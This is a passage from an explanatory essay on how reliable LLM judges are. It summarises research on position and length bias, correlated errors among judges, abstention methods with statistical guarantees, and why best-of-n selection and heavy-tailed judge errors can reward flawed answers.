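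A judge can give the same verdict each time it sees a pair of answers and still be influenced by their order. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 19 percent of MT-Bench pairs and 37 percent of JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988, and swapping changed its verdict on 12 percent of MT-Bench pairs and 22 percent of JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less repeatable, at 0.958, but swapping changed only 4 and 2 percent of its verdicts.

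Position bias is fairly easy to deal with because the developer controls the order of the answers. Randomising that order stops either system from gaining an advantage on average, although individual verdicts may still be wrong.

Length bias, a preference for longer answers regardless of quality, is harder to remove because length is part of the answer itself. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of each list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, preferred the padded version 91 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4.

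Judges have probably improved since then, but it is unclear by how much. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. However, their measure didn't hold quality fixed as the padding test did, and they warn that other rubrics or tasks might give different results. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges averaged only about 74 percent consistency in its length test with reasoning mode off, and that turning it on made them more robust.

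Tone can also affect a verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidates sound more assertive and measured how the judges' choices changed. With the baseline prompt, the probability of an outcome shifted by 4 to 11 percentage points. One alternative prompting method cut the shift to 2 points or less, while another raised it to between 8 and 14.

Human labels can also be consistent without measuring the right thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. The same judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others', so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. But their ratings depended partly on which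 article the summary was about and hardly at all on which system had written it, so they were little help in comparing systems.

The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's ratings did, which suggests that the judge wasn't the cause of the disagreement. Narayanan couldn't explain why the two groups of people differed. Both had the same instructions, but the experts rated the summaries twice and could see one another's first scores the second time. A judge's rate of agreement with people means little unless the developer also reports who those people were.

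### When judges agree with each other

Developers sometimes use several LLM judges and treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests legal work at the level of a magistrate, reports that four LLM judges ranked the competing models almost identically, and suggests that this reflects real differences in quality. That may be right, but judges with the same misplaced preferences would also produce matching rankings.

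LLM judges often agree with each other more than with people. On Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with one another 94 to 96 percent of the time, but with the website's visitors only 83 to 87 percent. This doesn't prove that the judges shared mistakes, because a single visitor's vote is noisy. A better test would also measure how often people agree with each other.

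*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with three human raters per item, using answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. When they scored how acceptable the language was, the average correlation was 0.36 both between two judges and between two people, but only 0.21 between a judge and a person. The judges were as consistent as the people, but they were rewarding something different. The results for spotting made-up information were similar. When they scored whether an answer met requirements that anyone could check, the correlation between judges and people rose to 0.42, close to the 0.47 between people.

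Judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch added a different kind of judge, a classifier called Jev that returns probabilities without written reasoning. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with graded scores. The three LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96 percent of their verdicts on these items, compared with about 50 percent expected if errors were independent. Some of these errors may be defensible, because 62 of the 72 from sets with several human raters were on items where the raters disagreed with one another.

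Shared errors limit how much voting among judges can help. In the Singapore study, all 14 judges missed the same 26 percent of the invalid feedback. If each judge had missed 75 percent independently of the others, all 14 would have missed only about 2 percent in common. A majority vote caught 19 percent of the invalid feedback, and rejecting an item whenever at least four judges objected caught 31 percent.

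Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, estimated that the errors of 32 models on language-inference tasks were so strongly correlated that the panel provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Some of this correlation would occur without any shared bias, because some items are difficult for everyone. But whatever the cause, a developer who uses 32 models as judges gets far less information than 32 independent judges would provide.

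One possible cause is that judges rely on the same surface features. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a pitch to investors for a Chinese tutoring company. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, praising its formatting and professional tone. Both missed that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. When each judge had to recall relevant knowledge and write its own rubric before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5, but Gemini's didn't change.

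Across 100 writing tasks, this procedure reduced agreement between judges. For answers by DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.43. Song and colleagues infer that much of the earlier agreement came from features such as fluency and confident tone. But judges using different rubrics would agree less anyway, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Still, the tutoring example shows how two judges can agree for the same bad reason.

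### Random and systematic error

Whether a judge's mistakes follow a pattern can matter more than how many it makes. In this example, two judges are each wrong on 20 percent of answers. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other always errs in favour of answers that sound confident and polished. Both grade the same 1,000 answers, 250 of each kind in the table.

| Kind of answer | Accepted by the judge with random errors | Accepted by the judge that favours polish |
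|---|---|---|
| Good and polished | 200 | 250 |
| Good and plain | 200 | 150 |
| Bad and polished | 50 | 100 |
| Bad and plain | 50 | 0 |

Both judges are right about 800 answers, and both have a kappa of 0.60, a true-positive rate of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 20 percent. But the first judge accepts half of the polished answers and half of the plain ones, while the second accepts 70 percent of the polished answers and 30 percent of the plain ones, even though the two styles are equally good.

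Suppose two systems write equally good answers, one in a polished style and the other in a plain one. With enough questions, the first judge's random errors average out and the systems get the same score. The second judge scores the polished system much higher, and more questions only make this false result look more certain. The second judge is making systematic errors, which favour a recognisable kind of output and so don't average out.

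Asking the first judge again can also improve its accuracy. If its errors are independent each time, the majority of five verdicts will be right 94 percent of the time. The second judge repeats its mistakes, so it stays at 80 percent. Yet the second judge would score higher on a repeatability test, because it always agrees with itself, while the first does so only 68 percent of the time. Real judges usually repeat their verdicts, so asking again helps them less, but their errors can still average out over many answers if the errors are unrelated to any feature of the answers.

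When a judge's errors favour polished answers, an optimisation loop can raise its score by making answers more polished without making them better. Random errors have no such pattern for a model to learn.

A developer can test for a systematic error by changing the style of an answer while keeping its content the same. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, a model rewrites a wrong answer to sound certain, without changing the factual claim. In the other, it reformats a mathematical solution like a textbook example and leaves any mistakes in place. If a judge accepts the new version more often, the style must be responsible. A developer can also find this problem with ordinary human labels, but only by recording the style of each answer and checking whether the judge accepts more of the bad answers when they are polished.

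## For which uses is a judge that errs one time in five good enough?

A judge that is wrong one time in five is good enough for narrowing down a large set of outputs. It can also show which of two systems is better, provided its errors don't favour the worse one, and it can decide the clear cases if people decide the doubtful ones. It is a poor basis for approving or blocking any single output, because a mistake there is neither averaged out across many judgments nor corrected.

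### Filtering a large pile

A judge that accepts 80 percent of good outputs and 20 percent of bad ones is right 80 percent of the time, whatever the mix of good and bad. If a developer uses it to filter 1,000 candidate training examples, of which 300 are good, it keeps 240 good examples and 140 bad ones. Filtering raises the share of good examples from 30 percent to 63 percent, but discards a fifth of the good ones.

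The result depends heavily on the share of examples that were good before filtering. This judge accepts good examples at four times the rate of bad ones, so it multiplies the ratio of good to bad by four, here from 3:7 to 12:7. If 10 percent of the examples were good to begin with, 31 percent of those kept would be good, rising to 90 percent if 70 percent were good to begin with.

The filter is worth using when good examples are easy to replace and the bad ones it misses do little harm. Generating another 250 candidates would make up for the 60 good examples lost. The filter also helps if a person will check the kept examples anyway, because they would find 240 good ones by reading 380 examples instead of 800. It is unsuitable for finding rare and valuable items, such as the few customer complaints that report a dangerous fault, because it would discard one in five of them and nobody would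 check the rejects.

In practice, LLM judges vary a good deal in how well they filter data. *Noise or Nuance* (2025) used one to check facts a language model had proposed for a database. Filtering raised the share of facts that were correct from 10 to 44 percent, while the share of wanted facts that the system found fell only from 31.0 to 30.5 percent. *DKL* (2026) had a judge rate question-and-answer pairs about books from 1 to 10 and kept only those that scored 10. This rule still let through about 29 percent of the pairs that people had identified as ill-formed, and it shrank one set from 2,269 pairs to 1,554.

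Cleaner training data doesn't always make a better product. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) trained a customer-support system with and without an LLM filter. The filter removed 14 percent of the training examples for the search component and 35 percent of those for the component that writes replies. With the filter, search found 70.8 percent of the relevant documents in its top 75 results, compared with 67.0 percent without it, and citations improved slightly. The helpfulness and correctness of the replies didn't detectably change.

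When a judge returns a score or a probability, the developer can also change the threshold for acceptance. With a stricter threshold, the judge in the example might accept 50 percent of the good examples and 5 percent of the bad ones. The accepted examples would then be 81 percent good, but half the good examples would be lost. With a looser threshold, the judge might accept 95 percent of the good examples and 45 percent of the bad ones, and only 48 percent of the accepted examples would be good.

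*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) shows the same trade-off on real data. It used 292 of the more than 1,300 expert-labelled recordings in *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which show AI agents carrying out tasks on websites. The agents succeeded in 32 percent of these 292 runs. Kev-4B, a model that returns a probability instead of a written verdict, found 88 percent of the successes with its threshold at 0.5, and 65 percent of the runs it accepted were real successes. The LLM judges were stricter. They found only 35 to 65 percent of the successes, but 77 to 89 percent of the runs they accepted were real successes. Someone collecting successful runs as training examples might prefer the stricter judges, while someone whose staff will review every accepted run might prefer Kev-4B.

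### Comparing two systems

Suppose system A answers 55 percent of questions well and system B 50 percent. If a system's share of good answers is q, the judge in the example passes 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q, of all its answers. That is 53 percent for A and 50 percent for B. A still scores higher, but the true gap of 5 points shrinks to 3.

The number of answers needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the smaller gap under the judge takes (5/3)², or about 2.8, times as many answers as perfect grading would. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, that is about 4,350 answers per system instead of 1,560. The multiple is larger for very good systems, and would be about five if A and B were right 90 and 85 percent of the time.

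This often saves money. At the prices quoted earlier for hate-speech labels, 1,560 human labels would cost about $130, while 4,350 machine labels would cost about $4.

The calculation assumes that the judge treats both systems alike. If it favours confident writing, and B writes more confidently, it might accept 30 percent of B's bad answers but only 20 percent of A's. B's pass rate then rises to 55 percent while A's stays at 53, so the worse system scores higher. A six-point difference in how often the judge accepts bad answers would be enough to hide A's lead.

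Mishler, in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, puts the condition in general form:

measured gap = true gap + (judge's average error on A − judge's average error on B)

When a judge ranks two systems, an error that is the same for both cancels out. Unequal errors still leave the ranking correct if they favour the better system, or if they favour the worse one by less than the true gap.

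*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that a judge that behaves the same way for every system is sufficient to recover the ranking when scores have two levels, but not when they have three or more. For example, suppose bad answers are worth 0, fair ones 1 and good ones 2, and the judge gives every fair answer a 2 but scores the others correctly. A system with half good and half bad answers correctly gets an average of 1.0. One with 80 percent fair and 20 percent bad answers should get 0.8 but gets 1.6, so the judge ranks the worse system higher even though it applies the same rule to both.

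### How well averaging works in practice

Mishler tested the idea for TensorZero, a company that makes software for building AI agents. The test used five tasks, each with 25 agent variants that had different prompts and models, and 50 runs per variant. A program computed the true score of every run. The table gives the correlation between the evaluator's scores and the true ones, first for single outputs of the same variant and then for variant averages. The last column gives the share of the 300 pairs of variants that the evaluator ordered correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent.

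| Task | Single outputs | Variant averages | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.81 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Wordle | 0.41 | 0.96 | 87% |
| Data extraction (named entities) | 0.08 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Data extraction (NDAs) | 0.28 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Business management | 0.22 | 0.50 | 64% |

The benefit of averaging is clearest on Wordle, where an evaluator that could barely tell a good game from a bad one identified the better variant in 87 percent of pairs. On the last two tasks, the evaluator identified the better variant less than two-thirds of the time. Noise in single verdicts doesn't explain the difference, because the evaluators for the two data extraction tasks were about equally weak on single outputs, with rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.24, but reached 0.79 and 0.38 on averages. Either the variants in the NDA task were closer in quality, or the evaluator's errors favoured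 some of them.

This is a vendor's own study, done under favourable conditions. A language model with access to training data wrote the evaluators and was told to match the true score as closely as possible. Nobody had tuned the variants to score well on these evaluators.

Academic studies have found the same pattern with LLM judges. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) had 48 judges score the answers of 63 systems to 500 prompts, then compared their rankings with Chatbot Arena's. The best judge reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, which is the share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It therefore ordered more than 90 percent of pairs as people did. Some judges also exaggerated real differences. Where people preferred the stronger system 80 percent of the time, one judge preferred it more than 90 percent of the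 time, which makes the stronger system easier to identify from few prompts.

A judge can correlate highly with people over many systems and still fail on the comparisons that matter. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding more varied systems raises the correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with 18 systems in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. Several judges had rank correlations above 0.9 with Chatbot Arena overall. When the researchers kept only pairs of similar quality, agreement fell sharply for almost every judge, even though they had removed the pairs that people couldn't tell apart. For a fixed number of judge calls, they recommend using more prompts rather than more comparisons on each prompt.

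Judges also misjudge particular systems. In the study by Gera and colleagues, many judges ranked Athene-70B first when people didn't, and the judges gave a median rank of 38 to a version of GPT-4 that people placed 27th. In *FindLink* (2026), the correlation between judge and human averages was 0.958 across 12 systems, but one system received 3.48 out of 5 from people and 2.25 from the judge.

### Why more verdicts don't rescue some judges

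Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five recent judges decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. People had a clear preference in 23 pairs of systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with individual human votes (kappas of 0.27 and 0.30), but 25 of their verdicts per pair reliably reproduced the human preference in 22 of the 23 pairs. In eight pairs, it took at least 50 human votes to do the same, so these judges' verdicts were less noisy than individual people's votes.

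Claude Opus 5.5's kappa was not much lower, at 0.20, but it failed to reproduce the human preference reliably in eight pairs with up to 100 verdicts each. GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, failed in 16. The judges favoured different systems. For instance, Opus rated Anthropic's systems more highly than people did, while Haiku rated them lower. Opus may not be the worse judge of quality, since Arena votes record what visitors liked, and a stronger model may give more weight to correctness. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may have hurt its results. But a developer who wants to know which system visitors will prefer would have done better with the two cheaper judges.

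*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gives the statistical reason why extra questions don't help. When judges disagree about particular systems, the error in a comparison includes a term σ²/n, where σ² measures that disagreement and n is the number of judges. This term doesn't depend on the number of questions. Adding judges shrinks it, but a preference that all the judges share would remain.

Repeating the comparison with a judge from another company is a useful but limited check. Han and Kim found that Luna reached a statistically clear conclusion in 14 of the 23 pairs and was right in only seven. Requiring Haiku to agree left eight conclusions, of which seven were right. But Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including one that both got wrong. Without human votes, a developer couldn't have told which agreements to trust.

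A significance test doesn't reveal the problem either. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found in simulations that tests on raw judge scores too often report differences that don't exist. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was greatest when agreement between judge and people was "almost perfect", probably because such a judge has so little random error that even a slight bias looks significant. A sample of human labels can correct the estimate.

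On some tasks, averaging verdicts is hardly better than relying on a single one. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, found rank correlations between LLM judges and human panels that were typically 0.35 or less and varied with the judge and the type of prompt. It advises against using LLM judges to rank models for such work.

### Letting the judge abstain

Another way to use a weak judge is to accept only its confident verdicts. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, turn this into a method with a guarantee. It needs a calibration set of items with human labels, 500 in most of their tests, and works as follows:

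1. Record the judge's verdict and its confidence on every labelled item.
2. Set a very strict confidence threshold and count how often the verdicts above it disagree with the human labels.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, allowing for luck in a sample of that size.
4. Lower the threshold gradually, and stop before the upper limit exceeds the rate the user will tolerate.

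Suppose the user will tolerate 10 percent disagreement, and 200 verdicts lie above the threshold. Twenty disagreements would match the target exactly, but the true rate could easily be higher. At the 90 percent confidence level that the researchers used, the threshold passes only if there are 14 or fewer. The guarantee then reads:

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here λ is the chosen threshold and α is the tolerated disagreement rate. The statement holds for at least 90 percent of the calibration sets a user might draw.

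The guarantee works with almost any measure of confidence, but a poor one makes the judge abstain too often. GPT-4 was overconfident both when the researchers used the probability it assigned to its verdict and when they asked it how sure it was. They got better results by showing the judge several sets of example preferences, each standing for a different annotator, and averaging its answers, so that confidence fell when the simulated annotators disagreed. For GPT-4, this roughly halved the gap between confidence and actual agreement with people.

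To save money, a cascade of judges starts with a cheap model and passes the item to a stronger one when the cheap model isn't confident enough. If the strongest model isn't confident enough either, the item gets no verdict. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, GPT-4 without abstention agreed with people about 78 percent of the time. With a target of 85 percent agreement, the cascade gave verdicts on 63 percent of comparisons, met the target in 91 percent of 1,000 trials, and used GPT-4 for fewer than a fifth of its verdicts. Choosing the confidence threshold that had worked on the calibration set, without allowing for chance, met the target in only 54 percent of trials with GPT-4.

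For a team with 1,000 comparisons, this would mean about 630 automatic verdicts, of which people might dispute up to about 95, and 370 harder-than-average items left for human review. When Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions per item, an average of 90 percent of people agreed with the majority on items the judge had decided, and 82 percent on items it had declined. One reviewer's opinion may therefore not be enough to settle one of these harder items.

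*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a measure of confidence that needs less computation. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities it gives that the same answer is better, so a judge that just favours whichever answer comes first scores near 50 percent and abstains. To calibrate the threshold for accepting verdicts with a 10 percent error tolerance, the method adds 0.1 to a total for each correct accepted verdict and subtracts 0.9 for each wrong one. It allows a threshold only if the total on the labelled items is at least 1.

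Four open models had error rates of 20 to 27 percent on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena when they judged every pair. SCOPE held their average error just under 10 percent, but they then judged only 25 to 58 percent of the pairs. With a stricter tolerance of 5 percent, Llama 3.1 70B judged 7 percent of MT-Bench pairs, down from 54 percent. SCOPE's guarantee is also weaker than the earlier one, because it limits the average error over possible calibration sets, and the error with a particular set can be higher.

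Other researchers have extended abstention beyond one judge comparing two answers. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge decides whether a single answer is correct, searches the web when it is unsure, and abstains if that doesn't help. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) handles more than two candidates by making a shortlist that probably contains the one people would prefer, then choosing from it only if the choice passes a statistical test. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) combines several judges.

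All these guarantees assume that new items resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from some models and judging answers from others, and the target still held more than 90 percent of the time. A bigger difference could cause the judge to miss the target. The guarantee also covers only the average over accepted verdicts, so the remaining errors may all favour one system or style.

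### Approving or blocking one output

Averaging doesn't help when a judge decides whether a particular answer reaches a user. Suppose 1 percent of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and a judge blocks 80 percent of the harmful replies and 20 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 replies, it blocks 80 harmful ones and 1,980 harmless ones, and lets 20 harmful ones through. About 96 percent of its blocks are mistakes. The same judge could still help show which of two chatbots produces more harmful replies, but it would need a very large sample because harmful replies are so rare.

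Mishler makes the same distinction, and wouldn't trust the Wordle evaluator to approve individual outputs even though it ranks variants well. The faults that most need blocking can also be the hardest to detect. *To Jev or Not to Jev* found that every judge detected pointless repetition well in the web-agent recordings, with F1 scores of 84 to 90 percent, but the LLM judges scored only 27 to 34 percent on unintended side effects. Kev-4B's estimated probability of a side effect never exceeded 0.425, so with its threshold at 0.5 it missed all 19 cases.

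Letting the judge abstain helps here if a person can check the doubtful outputs before they are sent. That may work for an email that can wait an hour, but it is harder to arrange for a live chat. Even then, a 10 percent error rate among the confident approvals would still let wrong replies through.

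## Why does choosing the best of many candidates demand more of the judge?

In best-of-n selection, the judge has to rank answers to the same question, which usually differ much less than answers to different questions. The top-scoring answer may have won because it is good or because the judge overrates it. If the judge's errors are random, selection still improves the output, but by less than it would with an error-free judge. If the judge overrates a recognisable kind of answer, drawing more candidates makes that kind more likely to win, and the winner can be worse than an answer picked at random.

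### When errors are random

The simplest model assumes that quality and score are jointly normal. Among a model's answers to one question, both then follow a bell curve, and the score tracks quality with some random noise. If r is the correlation between them, the judge prefers the better of two answers with probability

P(judge prefers the better answer) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

An agreement rate of 80 percent therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81, and 70 percent to about 0.59.

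When the judge picks the highest scorer out of n answers, the winner's expected quality, in standard deviations above the model's average answer, is

expected quality of the winner = r × m(n)

Here m(n) is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. A perfect judge would gain all of m(n), so r is also the share of the possible gain that a real judge achieves. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) calls this share "recovery". Recovery is 0 percent for a judge that does no better than random choice and 100 percent for one that always finds the best answer.

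In this model, a judge with 80 percent agreement recovers 81 percent of the possible gain and a judge with 70 percent agreement recovers 59 percent, however many candidates there are. Extra candidates can make up for a weaker judge. Choosing from 16 answers, the 70 percent judge gains 1.04 standard deviations, about as much as a perfect judge choosing from 4. Real gains sometimes grow about as much as the model predicts. When Zhang and colleagues went from 4 candidates to 40, the average gain rose by a factor of 2.2, close to the model's prediction of 2.1.

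An error rate of one in five looks quite tolerable on this evidence. But the calculation requires an agreement rate that counts ties and is measured on answers to the same question, similar to those the judge will choose between. Published rates seldom meet all three conditions.

### Ranking answers to the same question

A judge's scores can correlate with quality just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose answers to easy questions deserve about 9 out of 10 and answers to hard ones about 4. A judge that gives 9 to every answer to an easy question and 4 to every answer to a hard one will have a high correlation overall, but it can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

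Landesberg measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. Two came from the same model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores stored in the dataset, which themselves only approximate quality.

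The overall correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 within a prompt, after subtracting the prompt's average from each score. Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent of the variation in the reference scores. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest recovered 21 percent of the possible gain. That answer was the best one for 31.6 percent of prompts, compared with about 25 percent for random choice.

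Other judges did better. The table shows five that Landesberg compared on a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For all five judges, recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation, as the simple model predicts, while the overall correlation is higher. Claude Sonnet 4 has a higher overall correlation than GPT-4.1-mini but a lower within-prompt correlation. GPT-5.2's result shows that a good judge can capture most of the gain, and newer judges may capture more.

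The choice of candidates matters as much as the choice of judge. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21 to 67 percent, although it was no better at telling the other four answers apart. A small pilot instead used four fresh answers from a single model, as developers usually do for best-of-n. GPT-4.1-mini recovered just 2 percent of the gain, as measured by GPT-5.2's scores. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so that figure could easily be far off, but it gives no reason to expect selection to be easier when all the candidates come from one model.

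A longer list of candidates also gives the judge more chances to go wrong. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took the work of AI research agents and made copies with one fault inserted in each. Judges were less accurate when they had to score the original above all of 4 to 7 faulty copies than above just one. The drop was largest for the long records of an agent's steps and smaller for its final reports. Some drop is unavoidable, because the judge fails if even one copy outscores the original.

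### What ties cost

GPT-5 could give any whole number from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values. As a result, 67 percent of pairs of answers to the same prompt had identical scores. For 99 percent of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, and the system had to choose among them at random. In Landesberg's example, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the expected quality of the chosen answer is 0.74.

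Agreement rates that leave out ties hide this problem. When GPT-5 gave two answers different scores, it ranked them correctly 67.6 percent of the time. Counting each tie as a coin toss lowers the figure to 55.2 percent, which is much closer to how useful the scores were for selection.

Yes-or-no verdicts set an even stricter limit. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers to a question are good, and the judge accepts 80 percent of good answers and 20 percent of bad ones. As with the filter described earlier, 63 percent of the answers it accepts are good. If the system picks an accepted answer at random, it returns a good one 55 percent of the time with 4 candidates and 63 percent with 10. Going from 10 to 1,000 adds almost nothing, because the judge can't rank the answers it accepts. A perfect judge would find a good answer 76 percent of the time with 4 candidates and 97 percent with 10.

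One remedy is to ask the judge to compare answers directly. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg found that this cut GPT-5's ties from 60 to 4 percent and raised its recovery from 21 to 61 percent. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. Still, direct comparison clearly revealed differences that were missing from GPT-5's scores. When GPT-5 had scored two answers equally but their reference scores differed, it now nearly always chose one, and it was right 78.5 percent of the time.

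That improvement was for choosing between two answers, and it didn't carry over to four. When GPT-4.1-mini compared all six pairs in each set of four, it recovered 12 percent of the gain, against 26 percent with ordinary scores. For GPT-5 the figures were 69 and 80 percent. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts. GPT-5's scores also recovered nearly four times as much here as in the main test, so recovery measured in one setting may not hold in another.

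Averaging several scores for each answer also breaks ties, but that doesn't always lead to a better choice. With five scores per answer, the share of prompts with a tie at the top fell from 99 to 29 percent, while accuracy rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 percent. Rescaling the scores to match human ones can't help if it keeps the answers in the same order, because the same answer is still chosen.

### A flaw in one answer out of a hundred

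Random errors and ties reduce the gain from selection. A flaw that the judge reliably overrates can turn the gain into a loss.

Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers contain a made-up citation that the judge finds so impressive that it always gives them the top score. In a set of n answers, the chance that at least one has the flaw is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 4 percent for sets of four and 63 percent for sets of a hundred. Whenever a flawed answer is present, it wins.

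To see the effect on quality, suppose that flawed answers are 2 standard deviations worse than average and that the judge ranks all other answers perfectly. This judge would agree with people on about 98 percent of randomly chosen pairs, since only 2 percent contain exactly one flawed answer. The table compares it with the judge that agrees 80 percent of the time and makes only random errors.

| Candidates | Sets with a flawed answer | Winner's quality, 98 percent judge with the flaw | Winner's quality, 80 percent judge with random errors |
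|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.21 | 1.43 |
| 40 | 33% | 0.78 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.35 | 2.03 |

With 4 candidates, the judge with the higher agreement rate is slightly better. With 16 it is worse, and with 100 its choices are worse than random ones. An ordinary test would probably not reveal this in advance, because a sample of 50 labelled answers has a 61 percent chance of containing none with the flaw.

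Best-of-n does limit the damage. As Wahi points out, every answer it returns comes from the original model, so the chance of a rare flaw turning up depends on how rare it is and how many answers are drawn. If a flaw appears in 1 percent of answers, the judge can pick a flawed answer from a set of four at most 4 percent of the time. Training on the judge's scores has no such limit, because it changes how often the model produces the flaw.

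In practice, false approvals are often far more common than 1 percent. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judge them without running them. The judge's approval rate for a single program was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. When the judge picked the best of 16, that gap grew to 59 points, because the approval rate rose to nearly 90 percent while the share that passed rose only from 27 to 29 percent.

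When a larger model, Qwen3-8B, judged the same programs, the gap was 38 points. It fell to 23 when the model had to give its own answer before judging the candidate. The same instruction made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. A much stronger judge would probably approve fewer bad programs, and running the tests would be better still where tests exist.

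Quality stalled in Zhou's experiment, but it can also fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew.

### When a few errors are enormous

The flaw in the example made answers worse. Selection can also fail when the judge's errors are unrelated to quality, if a few of them are large enough.

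Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as quality plus error and examine how average quality changes when only answers above a very high score are kept. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The effect on average quality depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

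If the error is independent of quality and has a light enough tail, very high scores still indicate high quality. Suppose the score is the sum of quality and error, and both follow the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An answer that scores 10 then has an expected quality of 5, because the most likely way to reach that total is for quality and error to be equally large. If quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising as the required score rises.

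When a judge's error is heavy-tailed, huge errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose one answer in a thousand gets an undeserved bonus of 10 points. Only about one answer in 3.5 million has a quality above 5, so a score of 10 almost always belongs to an ordinary answer with the bonus. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of the selected answers returns to that of unselected answers as the required score rises. The bonus affects only about one pair in 500, so it barely changes the agreement rate.

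It is unclear how often this happens with real judges. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained on preferences to give each answer a single number. The models' scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. Many LLM judges score from 0 to 10 or answer yes or no, and a limit on the score rules out the strict mathematical version of the problem. The flaw in the previous example can still occur, because it needs only a top mark. The reassuring result for light tails also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice.

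### The winner's score is too high

Even when errors are random and the judge makes a good choice, the winner's score overstates its quality. Suppose each score is the answer's quality plus a random error that averages zero across all candidates, and the judge agrees with people 80 percent of the time. The best-scoring of 16 candidates then has an average score of 2.18 but an average quality of 1.43. With 100 candidates, the averages are 3.10 and 2.03.

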